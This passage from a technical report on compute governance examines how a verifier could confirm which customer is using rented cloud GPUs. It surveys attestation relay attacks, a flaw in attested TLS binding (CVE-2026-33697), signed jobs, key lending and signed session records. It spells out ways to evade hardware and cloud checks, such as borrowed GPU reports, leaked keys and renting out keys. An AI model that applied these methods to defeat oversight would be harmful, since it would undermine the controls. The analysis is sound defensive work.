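V also has a problem that Alice did not, since Alice is trying to detect the attack, whereas A may be carrying it out. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting a client application, covers a closer case. The protected service can't contact the client's attestation program directly, so the client application relays the request and returns the evidence. A malicious application can instead forward the request to another machine that has the expected software. V similarly depends on A to deliver the challenge to the right GPUs.

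### Borrowed GPU reports

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues carried out such a relay with NVIDIA GPUs, presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that provides a front end to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation this way while running without any hardware protection. This worked because the GPU report was not bound to a particular virtual machine.

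Chuang and colleagues could already produce false CPU reports when they did this. If the CPU report is accurate, V can at least check which software is running in the virtual machine and refuse any that would accept evidence from another machine's GPU. The defence depends on the CPU report and V's list of approved software, because the GPU report is the same in either case.

Putting the account in the nonce doesn't stop this attack, because the borrowed GPU receives *n*, signs it and returns a report that matches A's account.

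### Seven ways to bind a report to a connection

V could defend against this by questioning the virtual machine over an encrypted connection and requiring a report that refers to that connection. This is the idea behind attested TLS, which builds on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and the server each send a random value and a temporary public value called a key share. Each side combines its own secret with the other's key share to compute the same new secret. They derive one set of keys from this new secret to encrypt the rest of the handshake, in which the server proves its identity with a certificate, and another set to encrypt the application's data.

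In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report. Sending it during the handshake is called intra-handshake or early attestation. V would be the client, and the virtual machine would be the server.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed seven values that the server might put in its report to bind the report to the connection. They modelled the protocol in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, and tested three goals. Each goal requires that if the client accepts a report that the server produced, both must have used the same secret with that report. The secret is the shared secret in the first goal, the client's handshake key in the second and the client's application key in the third. A method that meets the third goal also meets the other two.

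The results appear in a longer draft by Sardar and a larger group, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026).

| Value in the report | Users | Shared secret | Handshake key | Application key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI, in an earlier specification | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2. Client's attestation nonce | None listed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
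| 3. Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | None listed | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Server's public key | None listed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| 6. Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry prototype, Meta's AI in its updated specification | Fails | Fails | Fails |
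| 7. Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier version of a draft internet standard | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| The researchers' own proposal | None | Meets | Meets | Fails |

V's account-bound nonce is a version of method 2 with the account hashed in, and it fails all three goals. If the virtual machine adds the hash of its own public key, as in the worked example, the result is method 6, which also fails all three.

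The third goal matters most because the application key protects whatever the client sends once it trusts the server. The handshake key encrypts only the end of the handshake, when the client hasn't yet authenticated the server. Sardar and colleagues consider this the core problem, since the report is bound to a party whose identity nobody has checked.

If a report is tied only to the client's nonce, an attacker can carry out the relay Parno described by sending the nonce to a genuine machine and returning that machine's report. Adding the server's public key stops this only while the matching private key stays inside the protected machine. An attacker with a copy of the private key can take a genuine report and complete the handshake in the server's place.

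### The vulnerability and the withdrawn draft

Sardar and colleagues reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. In March 2026 it became CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* describes the affected product, Cocos AI, as a confidential computing system for AI. Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 are vulnerable on both AMD and Intel processors. Their attestation reports are bound to a temporary TLS key but not to the TLS channel, so anyone who extracts the key can relay the session.

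Sardar and colleagues report that the industry prototype's maintainers declared it vulnerable on 17 July and archived it five days later, and that the draft standard that had used method 7 was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July. In September the company Privasys archived its early attestation code and switched to attestation after the handshake.

The ProVerif model covers only the case in which the server authenticates itself, and it leaves out connections that start from a key the two sides already share. The attack on public keys requires a leaked private key. That condition is hard to meet for an ordinary confidential service, because the owner wants to keep the key safe. V can't count on that, because the tenant may be willing to hand the key over.

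The key could also be weak from the start. Software in the virtual machine usually generates it. Sardar and colleagues point out that a valid report can cover a public key without showing how the private key was made or whether anyone else has it. They cite a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success.

### The reply from the other draft

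A different group, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, is still developing attestation inside the handshake. Their *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (2026) proposes a new binding value. Both sides hash the client's and server's complete opening messages and derive a base value from the hash. They combine that value with a hash of the server's public key, and the protected environment signs the result as part of its report.

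Sheffer and colleagues argue that a value derived from a connection's two opening messages resists relays as well as one taken from the finished connection would. Both messages contain fresh random values and key shares, so neither party alone can determine the derived value, and it differs for each connection. A report from one connection therefore can't match another. The messages don't have to be secret, because an eavesdropper who copies them still lacks the private values behind the key shares.

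Sardar and colleagues reject this. They report symbolic and computational proofs that the revised draft still misses the third goal. Their informal explanation is that the binding value doesn't come directly from a shared secret. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that their design still needs formal validation, so Sardar and colleagues currently have the better evidence on the formal goals.

For V, whether the value is public or secret may matter less than which values the virtual machine will sign. A relay between V and a genuine virtual machine is a party to its own connection with V, so it knows that connection's secrets as well as its public messages. The relay can therefore get a matching report under either design if the virtual machine signs anything the relay sends, but under neither if the virtual machine signs only values from its own connections.

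Sheffer and colleagues recognise this danger. In many deployments the TLS software runs outside the protected environment, so a compromised host could use the environment to sign values of its choice. They require the environment to check that the binding value matches a key it holds. They also list what the protocol can't guarantee by itself: that the environment generated the key, that the key never leaves it, and that the TLS software works correctly. A valid signature doesn't establish any of these properties, though a platform might attest to some of them, or users might inspect the source code.

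### Attesting after the handshake

The alternative is to complete the handshake first and then send a report bound to a value from the finished connection. An IETF draft does this by carrying the evidence in exported authenticators, an existing way to prove an identity over an established TLS connection. A verifier can also ask for new evidence while the connection stays open, whereas under the early design the simplest way to get fresh evidence from a server is to reconnect.

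Sardar and colleagues believe that this approach can meet the third goal by itself. They see no security property that early attestation would add, so they consider it unnecessary complexity. But slides from a March meeting (IETF, 2026) listed further work on the formal analysis of the later approach, so the evidence for its security is weaker than the evidence for the attacks on its rival. The two camps overlap, since Sheffer presented the first version of the post-handshake draft.

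The IETF's *SEAT* meeting notes record Paul Wouters asking how to prevent an application from using the connection before attestation has succeeded. The connection is ready for use after the handshake, so a careless application might send confidential data immediately. V could wait for the report before drawing any conclusion, so this risk affects V less than it affects someone sending trade secrets to a server.

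### Session attestation

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, deal with the waiting problem directly. Their system, TLSLatch, binds the report to the temporary key share *Y* that the server sends in the current handshake. The report contains

*b* = H(server-role tag, group, *Y*)

where the group identifies the mathematical setting of the key exchange. The client reads *Y* from its own connection, computes *b* and compares. Meanwhile, a program on the client's machine holds back all outgoing traffic after the first message, and releases it only if the report passes.

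On the server, a second program watches the virtual machine's network traffic. It records each key share and the local connection that sent it, and checks that the connection is still active before requesting a report. Nobody can give this program a key share of their own choosing and have it attested. The program provides the check that a bare GPU or CPU lacks, as long as V can confirm from the measurements that an unaltered copy is running.

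Gu, Chen and colleagues prove that stealing the server's long-term certificate key is not enough to impersonate the protected machine. If a client sends a random secret of *ℓ* bits, an attacker who has stolen the key has at most a negligibly better chance of recovering the secret than 2^−*ℓ*, the chance of guessing it. The proof assumes that the approved software keeps the temporary private key inside the virtual machine, and that clients don't resume old sessions or send data before the handshake.

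It also assumes that the attacker doesn't control a protected environment that the client would accept. Gu, Chen and colleagues treat such control as a separate route to the same attack, because if anyone can rent a genuine confidential virtual machine, so can an attacker with the right credentials. C is in this position. It rents a protected machine, so it doesn't have to imitate one.

V could still combine the two mechanisms by adding *Y* to the fields of the account-bound nonce. The CPU report would then cover the account, A's public key and the live connection. If V received a message signed with A's key over that connection, V would know that the key's user could at least communicate through the attested machine. This rules out a relay that only forwards reports from a distance, provided that the approved software does not reveal its connection keys or accept messages from A for forwarding.

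TLSLatch also has a batch mode, in which the two sides record their connections and the server attests to a list of them later. The attestation comes too late to protect a secret sent over the connection, but V sends no secrets and might need only an hourly confirmation. The server also counts each observation in at most one batch, so a tenant running the approved program couldn't use a single connection to satisfy two audits.

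### Naming the machine

Session attestation shows that V is connected to some approved virtual machine, but not that the machine belongs to P. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) addresses this much as Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement does. An organisation signs a certificate for the permanent identifier of each CPU it manages, and a report from any other machine fails because it contains a different identifier. The organisation can revoke the certificate when it sells or retires the machine.

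This is a modern form of Parno's repair, because someone the verifier trusts states which chip is where. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a check on Intel's TDX. Unlike Data Center Execution Assurance, it doesn't need a TPM, and it works with processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, although Sakurai had to emulate the Arm hardware.

The certificate proves who manages the machine. If C rents another of P's servers, that server's report also carries a CPU identifier signed by P, and A could relay the report to V. To detect this, V would have to ask P which identifiers belong to the server A rented. P could also list GPU identifiers, since each GPU's token contains a unique one, and V could then reject a report borrowed from a chip outside A's server. But the list would come from P, so it wouldn't help if P were colluding.

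### Joint CPU and GPU reports

Trust Authority can check a CPU and up to eight GPUs in one request. Client software collects evidence separately from the confidential virtual machine and the GPU driver, then sends it all to Intel. Intel verifies the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. Intel's token includes the one NVIDIA returns, so V receives one signed file with claims about both kinds of chip.

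Two chips can appear in one file without being in the same machine. Intel's documentation allows the GPU's server to be local or remote. In the sample token there, the CPU section has the nonce "aaaaa" and the GPU section has a 32-byte value with no obvious connection to it. V would need to know how the software derived each nonce before treating the two answers as a pair.

Spina and colleagues' rule for deriving both nonces from the same inputs solves that part, but it can't stop someone from sending the derived nonce to a GPU in another building, because that GPU will sign it like any other nonce.

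A stronger link might come from the encrypted channel between the virtual machine and its GPU, which Intel says they create by exchanging keys. If the GPU signed a fingerprint of the channel's key along with the nonce, and the virtual machine put the same fingerprint in its report data, V could check that both reports referred to the same channel. A borrowed GPU would have a channel with some other virtual machine, so the fingerprints would differ. This check would still depend on trustworthy software in the virtual machine and a CPU signing key that hadn't been stolen, because an attacker who can forge CPU reports can copy any fingerprint into them.

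### What the repairs leave unproved

Suppose V combines all these measures. It sends an account-bound nonce over a live connection, accepts only approved software, checks the chip identifiers against P's list and requires matching CPU and GPU reports.

| What happens | Can V detect it? |
|---|---|
| A returns a report from a machine outside P's data centre | Yes, if P's list is accurate |
| A returns a report from another of P's servers | Only if the list also shows which server A rented |
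| The virtual machine presents a borrowed GPU report | Yes, if the CPU report is genuine and the approved software uses only its own GPUs |
| C runs the virtual machine and forwards V's challenge to A for a signature | Only if the approved software prevents forwarding |
| C runs the virtual machine and has a copy of A's private key | No |
| P registers C's public key under A's account | No |

This approach relies heavily on the requirement for approved software, but a tenant that trains AI models usually wants to run its own code. V could approve a small program that handles attestation and let the tenant choose everything else, but this would work only if the tenant's code couldn't interfere with that program. A tenant with full control of the operating system can probably take the program's keys or feed it false information about the network.

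Better attestation can't resolve the cases in the last two rows, because every report in them is true. Sardar and colleagues quote a spokesperson for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security who made a similar point about confidential computing in general, that it doesn't remove the dependence on other services such as identity and key management.

Even if A never shares its key, its answers don't show who uses the GPUs between challenges. Answering a challenge takes the GPUs very little time, and V learns nothing from it about the jobs they run. A could connect to the server once an hour, answer V's challenge with its own key, and leave the GPUs to C for the other 59 minutes.

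## Workload keys held by the customer

A could let C use the server between V's hourly challenges because the GPUs will run jobs without A's key. A workload key is meant to prevent this. It is a private key, held by the customer, that must sign or unlock each job before it runs. C would then need A's key for every job, not just once an hour.

### From the customer check to a signed job

Cloud providers already sell most of the parts, although they built them to protect customers' data. Put together for V's purpose, they would work like this:

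1. An issuer, which could be P or an independent body, checks A's identity.
2. A generates a key pair inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs and decrypts on request without revealing the private key.
3. The issuer asks A to sign a random value, which shows that A can use the private key. It then issues a certificate that links the public key to A's KYC file.
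4. For each job, A either signs a hash of the software or encrypts something the job needs, such as a model's weights, and keeps the decryption key.
5. The server starts a signed job only if the signature and the certificate are valid. An encrypted job can start only after A's key service has checked the server's attestation report and released the decryption key.

An independent issuer would make collusion harder. With the account-bound nonce, P could register C's public key under A's account without anyone noticing. If V accepts only keys that a regulator has certified, P can't do this alone, and A would have to approve C's jobs itself.

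### AMD's identity block

AMD's SEV-SNP processors can already check a customer's signature when a virtual machine starts. The host loads the machine's first memory pages one at a time, and firmware on the chip updates a running hash called the launch digest. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* gives the rule in simplified form:

*LD* := H(*LD* ‖ page ‖ page metadata)

When the host has finished loading, it may pass the firmware an identity block that the customer prepared in advance. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines its 96 bytes:

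| Field | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Launch digest | The value the customer expects | 48 bytes |
| Family ID | A label the customer chooses | 16 bytes |
| Image ID | A second label the customer chooses | 16 bytes |
| Version | The format of the block | 4 bytes |
| Guest security version | The version number of the customer's software | 4 bytes |
| Policy | Settings for the launch, such as whether to allow debugging | 8 bytes |

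The host also passes the customer's public key, known as the ID key, and a signature over the whole block. The firmware compares the expected launch digest with the one it computed and the policy with the one the host used, then verifies the signature. The virtual machine starts only if every check succeeds, and every later attestation report then contains a SHA-384 hash of the ID key.

A second key, the author key, can sign the ID key, and the report then also includes the author key's hash. AMD doesn't prescribe who should hold the author key, but the issuer would be a suitable holder. A would sign the block, the issuer would sign A's key, and V would find the hashes of both keys in a single report signed by the chip.

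A virtual machine can request a secret key from the firmware, for example to encrypt its disk. The firmware derives this key partly from the author key, or from the ID key if there is no author key. A drawback of putting the issuer in the author's place is that two of the issuer's customers who used the same processor one after the other could get the same secret key if the other inputs matched. P could prevent this by giving each customer a different value in the host data field, which is also an input.

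The identity block has no field for a chip, a nonce, a date or an account. Once A has signed it, anyone with a copy can start the same software on any suitable AMD machine, as often as they like. The attestation report normally includes the chip's identifier and has room for V's nonce. But the author's signature covers only the ID key, so nothing in the report shows whether the issuer's approval has expired.

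The firmware also accepts a block signed with any key, or no block, so C could sign its own software with its own key and start it normally. Either V has to compare the hash in the report with a list of certified keys, or P has to do so before each launch.

A hash in that field doesn't even have to belong to somebody's key. Edgeless Systems sells Contrast, which runs containers in confidential virtual machines. The company wanted the firmware's checks without asking customers to trust it as a signer, so Contrast picks the signature first and then works out a public key that fits it. In ECDSA, the signature scheme AMD uses, a signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. Contrast always uses *r* = 2 and *s* = 1 and computes

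*Q* = *r*⁻¹(*sR* − *eG*)

where *Q* is the public key, *e* is derived from the block's hash, *G* is a standard point on the curve and *R* is a point whose first coordinate is *r*. To find the private key, someone would need to know which multiple of *G* equals *R*, and that is computationally out of reach. The firmware therefore accepts a signature from a key that nobody holds. An issuer that skipped the third step above could certify a key like this by mistake.

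Large clouds have made little use of the identity block. *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement*, by enclaive, a company that sells confidential-computing software, compares reports from the three providers. AWS and Google left the ID key field empty, Azure supplied its own identity block, and none of the three used the author key. But a provider that controls its own hypervisor, as P does, could pass A's block to the firmware. The tools may need some work, because the open-source *sev* library, documented on Docs.rs, has a function that reads both signing keys from files, which doesn't suit a key that never leaves an HSM.

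More basically, the launch digest covers only what the host loads at the start. For Contrast, this is the operating system's kernel, the initial RAM disk and the startup command. The digest doesn't cover the GPUs or a training script that the machine downloads an hour later. If A signs a general-purpose system that accepts remote logins, A has in effect approved every job that anyone runs on it afterwards.

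Nitro Enclaves have a similar feature. Register 8 holds a hash of the certificate that signed the enclave's software. According to AWS's *nitro-cli sign-eif*, an enclave with an invalid certificate fails to start. The signing key can stay in AWS's key management service.

### Releasing a secret to an attested machine

The other approach is to withhold a key the job needs until the machine passes attestation. Azure's version is Secure Key Release. According to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)*, the customer creates a key in an HSM-backed vault, marks it as exportable and attaches a policy listing the claims an attestation token must contain. The virtual machine presents a token from Microsoft's verification service to the vault. If the token satisfies the policy, the vault encrypts the key so that only that machine can read it. Microsoft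 says that on AMD machines the vault does this with a temporary public key from the virtual TPM.

The policy applies in addition to ordinary login permissions. Microsoft's example requires only an AMD confidential virtual machine that complies with Azure's rules, so a machine that C rented on Azure would qualify. The permissions keep C out, so the link to A still depends on a login.

AWS's key service keeps the main key and returns only what the enclave asked it to decrypt. According to AWS, the service checks the attestation document against the key's policy and encrypts the result under a public key in that document. An example policy from AWS requires both a named role in a particular account and a particular hash of the enclave's software. This ties an account to a measurement, as V wants. However, under the default policy the account that owns the key has full access to it, so A could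 decrypt the same data without an enclave and pass it to C.

Customers can sometimes choose a verifier other than the cloud provider, which helps if they suspect P. Google's access system can accept tokens from Intel. Microsoft's guide allows only Microsoft's own verification service, but *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* doesn't rule out correctly formatted tokens from other services. A could also keep its keys on its own premises. Google Cloud describes how a system outside its cloud can request a token with its own nonce and check the token before granting access.

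Key release can control startup. According to Microsoft, when an Azure confidential virtual machine boots, its AMD report goes to the verification service, and the resulting token releases the keys that decrypt the virtual TPM's stored state. Customers can manage the disk encryption keys themselves, so if A had encrypted a machine's disk, the machine couldn't start normally without A's key.

But C can bring its own software and data to the server, so it doesn't need A's disk or any secret that A holds. Key release therefore restricts C only if something on the server blocks every job that a certified key hasn't unlocked. That could be P's job scheduler, or a small loading program that V has approved and that the tenant's code can't interfere with.

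Releasing a key is also hard to undo. Microsoft allows release only for exportable keys, because the key has to leave the HSM and enter the virtual machine's memory. Software there can keep the key or send it elsewhere. A should therefore sign jobs with one key and encrypt data with another, since only the signing key can stay in the HSM permanently.

### What a valid signature proves

A's HSM could sign an order that covers the details missing from AMD's block:

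*σ* = Sign(*sk*, purpose ‖ software hash ‖ processor identifier ‖ GPU identifiers ‖ start ‖ end ‖ *n*)

where *sk* is A's private key and *n* is V's nonce. The three mechanisms then compare as follows:

| | Identity block | Key release | Signed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it identify the software? | Yes, as loaded at launch | Yes, if the policy lists a measurement | Yes, by its hash |
| Does it identify the machine? | No | Only if the policy names one | Yes |
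| Is it recent? | No | Yes, if the service requires fresh evidence | Yes |
| Does it appear in the attestation report? | Yes, as a hash of the key | No | Only if software puts it in the report data |
| What stops a job without it? | P or V rejects the machine | The job lacks a secret it needs | P or an approved loader refuses the job |

If *σ* is valid and the attestation reports show the same software and chips, V knows that someone who could use A's key approved this job on this machine. Like the provider's tokens, the signature would also make it hard for A to deny the job later.

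V still doesn't know who asked for the job. The software's hash is the same whether an engineer at A wrote it or C sent it to A and asked A to sign it. The signature also doesn't show who will receive the trained model, so V can't tell who the end user is.

### Lending a key

C could ask A for a copy of the key, but this is risky if the two companies don't trust each other. C could use the copy for jobs that get A into trouble, and A could never be sure that C had deleted it. If A instead keeps the key and signs each of C's jobs, C depends on A to keep signing. Trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that also make confidential virtual machines possible, can remove much of this risk.

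*Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, distinguishes being able to use a key from holding it without restrictions. A standard proof of knowledge convinces a verifier that the prover knows a secret. The formal definition requires that a hypothetical procedure, called an extractor, be able to recover the secret from the prover. But it treats everything on the prover's side as one machine, even if different parties control different parts.

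Vote-selling is the main example Kelkar and colleagues give of what they call an encumbered key. Alice's voting key exists only inside a protected environment, which will sign a ballot only for Bob. Alice and the environment can together prove knowledge of the key, although Alice can't vote as she likes. Because the environment can attest to the restriction, a buyer can pay for her vote without trusting her. Several parties can also encumber a key without special hardware if each holds a share of it and they compute signatures jointly.

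Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a working cryptocurrency wallet that lets people rent out the use of an address. A protected environment generates the address's private key, and nobody sees it. A policy determines who may obtain a signature on which message, and it can bar the owner from using the key while someone else rents it. The person who created the address learns nothing private about what the renters do. Other users of the blockchain see no direct sign of the rental, even though many cryptocurrency services assume that one person or organisation controls each address.

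In one of their examples, which closely resembles V's problem, a service admits only addresses on an approved list. A person on the list could rent out their address, and the service would keep treating the renter as the approved person. A certified workload key works like an approved address, so A could in principle rent it to C under similar conditions, such as a limit on the number of jobs. Austgen and colleagues also note that a renter could divide up its access and pass it on without the wallet detecting this.

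Workload keys are somewhat harder to rent out than cryptocurrency. Austgen and colleagues observe that the private key gives complete control of a blockchain asset, whereas ordinary online services can be accessed in other ways, such as by resetting a password. Similarly, A could take C's money and then ask the issuer to cancel the certificate or have P shut down the server. C might accept that risk if it paid by the week. If A and C have the same owners, they probably trust each other, and A can sign whatever C sends.

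### Locking the key in hardware

One response is to require that the key never leave an HSM, which the issuer can verify remotely. Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* describes a signed statement that a key was generated in a certified HSM and remains there.

Keeping the key in an HSM prevents copying, which is useful because stolen keys are a real danger. But A can still lend C the use of the key, since the HSM signs for anyone with the right permissions and A can grant those to C. The HSM may make lending safer for A, who can withdraw the permissions later and know that C has no copy.

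### Proofs of complete knowledge

Kelkar and colleagues propose that a verifier demand evidence of complete knowledge, meaning that someone has the key in the clear and can use it for anything. Their proofs require the key to pass through a channel that the prover can read. Formally, the chance that the verifier accepts is at most negligibly greater than the chance that an eavesdropper on this channel obtains the key.

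One of their two methods uses a protected environment to show that a key has not always been confined to another one. The prover gives the key to a small program inside the protected environment, and the program attests that it received the key. The method assumes that nobody can practically run one protected environment inside another, so the key must have been outside a protected environment at some point. If the hardware's security were broken, an attacker could forge the attestation.

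The other method uses a chip made for mining bitcoin. In a common type of proof, the prover has a secret *w* and the public key *g*^*w*. It picks a random *k*, sends *g*^*k*, receives a challenge *c* and answers *s* = *k* + *cw*. One answer reveals nothing useful about *w*. Two answers with the same *k* but different challenges reveal it, because

*w* = (*s* − *s*′) / (*c* − *c*′)

Kelkar and colleagues add a puzzle in which the prover must hash a very large number of such answers before a deadline. Mining chips are fast enough to meet it, but they accept only unencrypted input. With high probability, two answers with the same *k* pass through the chip, and its operator can calculate the key from them.

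It would be odd to require every cloud customer to have a mining chip. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) reduces the number of hashes by making the prover compute them in sequence. This works especially well against parties who hold shares of a key, because they have to exchange messages at each step. A memory-intensive variant protects better against trusted execution environments. Honest users might then be able to complete the proof on standard hardware.

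Proofs that were easier to produce would still not solve V's problem, because C doesn't need exclusive control of A's key. A vote buyer does need exclusive control, since Alice could otherwise vote differently. A can hold its key without restrictions, pass every proof, and still sign C's jobs because C pays it to.

Kelkar and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof shows only that *some* entity has the whole key. If C owns the hardware, C learns the key and A may not. They consider this enough to deter vote-selling when the voting key also controls the voter's money. But a workload key might control only access to P's server.

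The proof also conflicts with the requirement to keep the key in an HSM, because A would have to show both that somebody can read the key and that nobody can. For a key that signs jobs on expensive hardware, V should probably prefer the HSM, because honest customers can have their keys stolen too.

A version of the idea may still be useful when A replaces a key. Kelkar and colleagues describe key-coupling, a proof that one party has complete knowledge of two private keys at once. They suggest it for people who have passed a KYC check with one cryptocurrency address and want to use another. An issuer could use it to certify A's new key without repeating the check, if A could read both keys.

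### Expiry and revocation

Short-lived certificates limit how long a mistake can last. If each certificate is valid for 24 hours, the issuer can refuse to renew A's after learning that A has lent its key, and V will reject new jobs that use the key within a day. The issuer can also revoke certificates by publishing a list of cancelled ones, which V can reject as soon as it receives the list.

Both measures depend on somebody finding out. Until then, A can renew the certificate every day while C keeps using it. But the issuer can ask at each renewal whether anyone else is using the server. A would have to repeat its false answer each time, which could make a later prosecution easier.

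Neither measure stops a job that is already running. AMD's firmware checks the identity block once, at launch, and puts the same key hash in every report for as long as the virtual machine exists. A training run that started on Monday could continue for weeks after the issuer cancelled A's certificate on Tuesday. P would have to shut the job down, or the approved loader would have to require a new signed order at regular intervals.

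### Making it costly to share

Another approach allows users to share credentials but gives them a reason not to. In *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001), Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya proposed two deterrents for pseudonymous credentials. The first ties the credential's secret to a valuable key from outside the system, such as one that controls a bank account, so anyone who learns the secret can also get that key. The second ties all of a user's credentials together, so that lending one means lending all of them.

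Both deterrents work by exposing a secret to the borrower. Encumbrance weakens them because C can obtain signatures without learning the secret. A proof of complete knowledge would restore some of the deterrence, since whoever completed it must see the key. But if A signs on C's behalf, A doesn't expose anything and the deterrent has no effect.

These deterrents also work better on people than on companies. Someone who lends out a personal credential might risk their savings, whereas C's backers could set up A as a shell company with no other credentials and an almost empty bank account. An established company would be unwise to let one key control both its bank account and its computing jobs, because anyone who stole the key would control both.

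A cash deposit avoids that. Kelkar and colleagues mention deposits as a practical disincentive to sharing keys in one voting system. Suppose A loses a deposit *D* if V discovers the lending, the chance of discovery is *p*, and C pays A a fee *f*. If A cares only about money, lending is unprofitable when

*pD* > *f*

If C pays $200,000 and A puts the chance of discovery at 5 percent, the deposit has to exceed $4 million. That could easily be more than the server costs, and honest customers would have to put up the same amount. At a 50 percent chance of discovery, $400,000 would be enough. So V would do better to improve detection than to raise the deposit, but neither the signature nor the certificate helps much with detection.

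### Why companies need to delegate

A strict rule that only A may use A's key would be impossible to follow, because a company can act only through people. An employee, or an automated system that an employee configured, approves the job. A might also hire a contractor to manage its servers. The HSM can't distinguish a contractor who works for A from an employee of C, because the difference is in their contracts and in who receives the results.

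Cloud providers design their products for this kind of delegation. Google's tutorial *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* describes a fictional company, Primus, that owns a machine-learning model, and another, Secundus, that runs the model on its own images. Primus releases the model only to attested software, so it doesn't have to trust Secundus. One company grants access and a different one operates the machine, and both are behaving properly.

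Customers also delegate software approval. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions*, a policy can require a container to have a signature that matches a particular public key, which lets several companies agree on software that may process their data. Google explains that the data owner then authorises the signer to decide which versions are acceptable. The owner might never look at an individual job.

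Requiring complete knowledge would be particularly awkward for a company. Many organisations divide control of an important key so that no single employee can misuse it, for instance by requiring two people to approve each signature. Such a key is encumbered by Kelkar and colleagues' definition. To pass the proof, A would have to let one person or machine see the whole key, which the division was meant to prevent.

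V could instead ask A to declare its delegates. A would sign a short certificate naming the contractor's public key, the permitted jobs and an end date, and the contractor would sign jobs with its own key. Honest companies would lose little by this, and V could tell which company was operating the server. With AMD's two keys, A's could be the author key and the contractor's the ID key, although V would then have to check the issuer's certificate for A separately. A could still conceal C by not declaring it and signing C's jobs with A's own key.

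## Signed records of who held which chips and when

A nonce shows that the GPUs answered at ten o'clock, and a signed order shows that A approved a job before it started. V also needs to know what happened in the hours between, and may not learn which hours matter until months later. A session record is a signed entry stating which account held which chips, for which job and over what period. If P writes one for every hour of A's rental, V can later check them for gaps and contradictions.

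### What a session record contains

The format below is an illustration, not a published standard.

| Field | Contents for A's server | Use to V |
|---|---|---|
| Account | P's name and A's account number | Leads to A's KYC file |
| Customer's key | A's public key | Leads to A's signed order for the job |
| Chips | Identifiers of the CPU and the eight GPUs | Exposes two accounts that hold the same chip at once |
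| Job | Hash of the software A approved | Can be matched later with a copy of the software |
| Attestation | Hash of the CPU and GPU reports from that hour | Fixes the state of the machine |
| Start and end | Two times, at most an hour apart | Exposes gaps and overlaps |
| Sequence number | 1 for the server's first record, then 2, and so on | Exposes a record missing from the middle |
| Previous record | Hash of the record before it | Exposes later changes |

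Hourly records suit long jobs, because with one record per job, a three-week training run would leave nothing in the log until it finished. P should also number the records by server, not by account. Otherwise P could number C's sessions in a separate sequence, and A's records would still show no gap.

Each record needs a new attestation report because an old one is only a snapshot. Lucid Computing, a company that builds verification tools, makes this point in its guide *Independent Attestation Verification*.

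The report also helps date the record. It contains V's nonce, so P can't have written the record before V issued the nonce. If P has to send V a hash of each record within the hour, V also knows that P had written the record by the time the hash arrived. The session's start and end times still come from P.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) adds a step that V could copy. It describes a market in which owners of idle GPUs sell AI inference, which means running trained models for other people. Before each job, the gateway that distributes the work signs an "envelope" containing the model's hash, the price, the deadline and other terms, and the buyer and the GPU's owner each keep a copy. Afterwards, the owner and the gateway both sign a receipt. Every accepted job must end in a receipt or an abort record, so an envelope with neither indicates a missing record.

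### Who could sign the records

A signer can vouch only for what it can observe, and none of the candidates can observe everything in the record.

The GPU runs the computation, but current GPUs can't keep the log securely. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed logging, and that anyone with privileged access to the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "guarantee processors" for AI chips, which would issue receipts for the data a chip processed and combine them into summaries. Such a receipt could describe a training run in some detail but could not identify the customer running it.

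A network device can observe what enters and leaves the server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes all of a cluster's traffic. The operator keeps the inputs and outputs, and a verifier can later have some of the work repeated and compare the hashes. Storing a hash for every network frame would take a lot of space, but if the device produced only one hash per month, the verifier would have to repeat a month's work to check it. The device could also record network addresses, although C can hide its address by connecting through A.

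| Signer | What it can observe | What whoever controls it could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Its own identity, firmware and activity | On current chips, the activity counters |
| Network card | Times, volumes and addresses of traffic | Any of these, if P controls the card's firmware |
| Hypervisor | Which virtual machine holds which GPUs, and when | Assignments, times and whole sessions |
| P's account system | Which account ordered and paid for the machine | The account, or the existence of a session |
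| A, by countersigning | The jobs it approved and the hours it paid for | For whom it did the work |

On a bare-metal server the tenant installs the hypervisor, so C could falsify that row instead of P.

Having P sign the record and A countersign it is probably the most practical combination. P gains by overstating the hours and A gains by understating them, so a record that both have signed is good evidence of how long A's account held the server. But neither company loses anything if the record leaves C out. If P and A are colluding, they can also agree privately on the bill, and the countersignature then adds very little.

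### Hash chains and append-only logs

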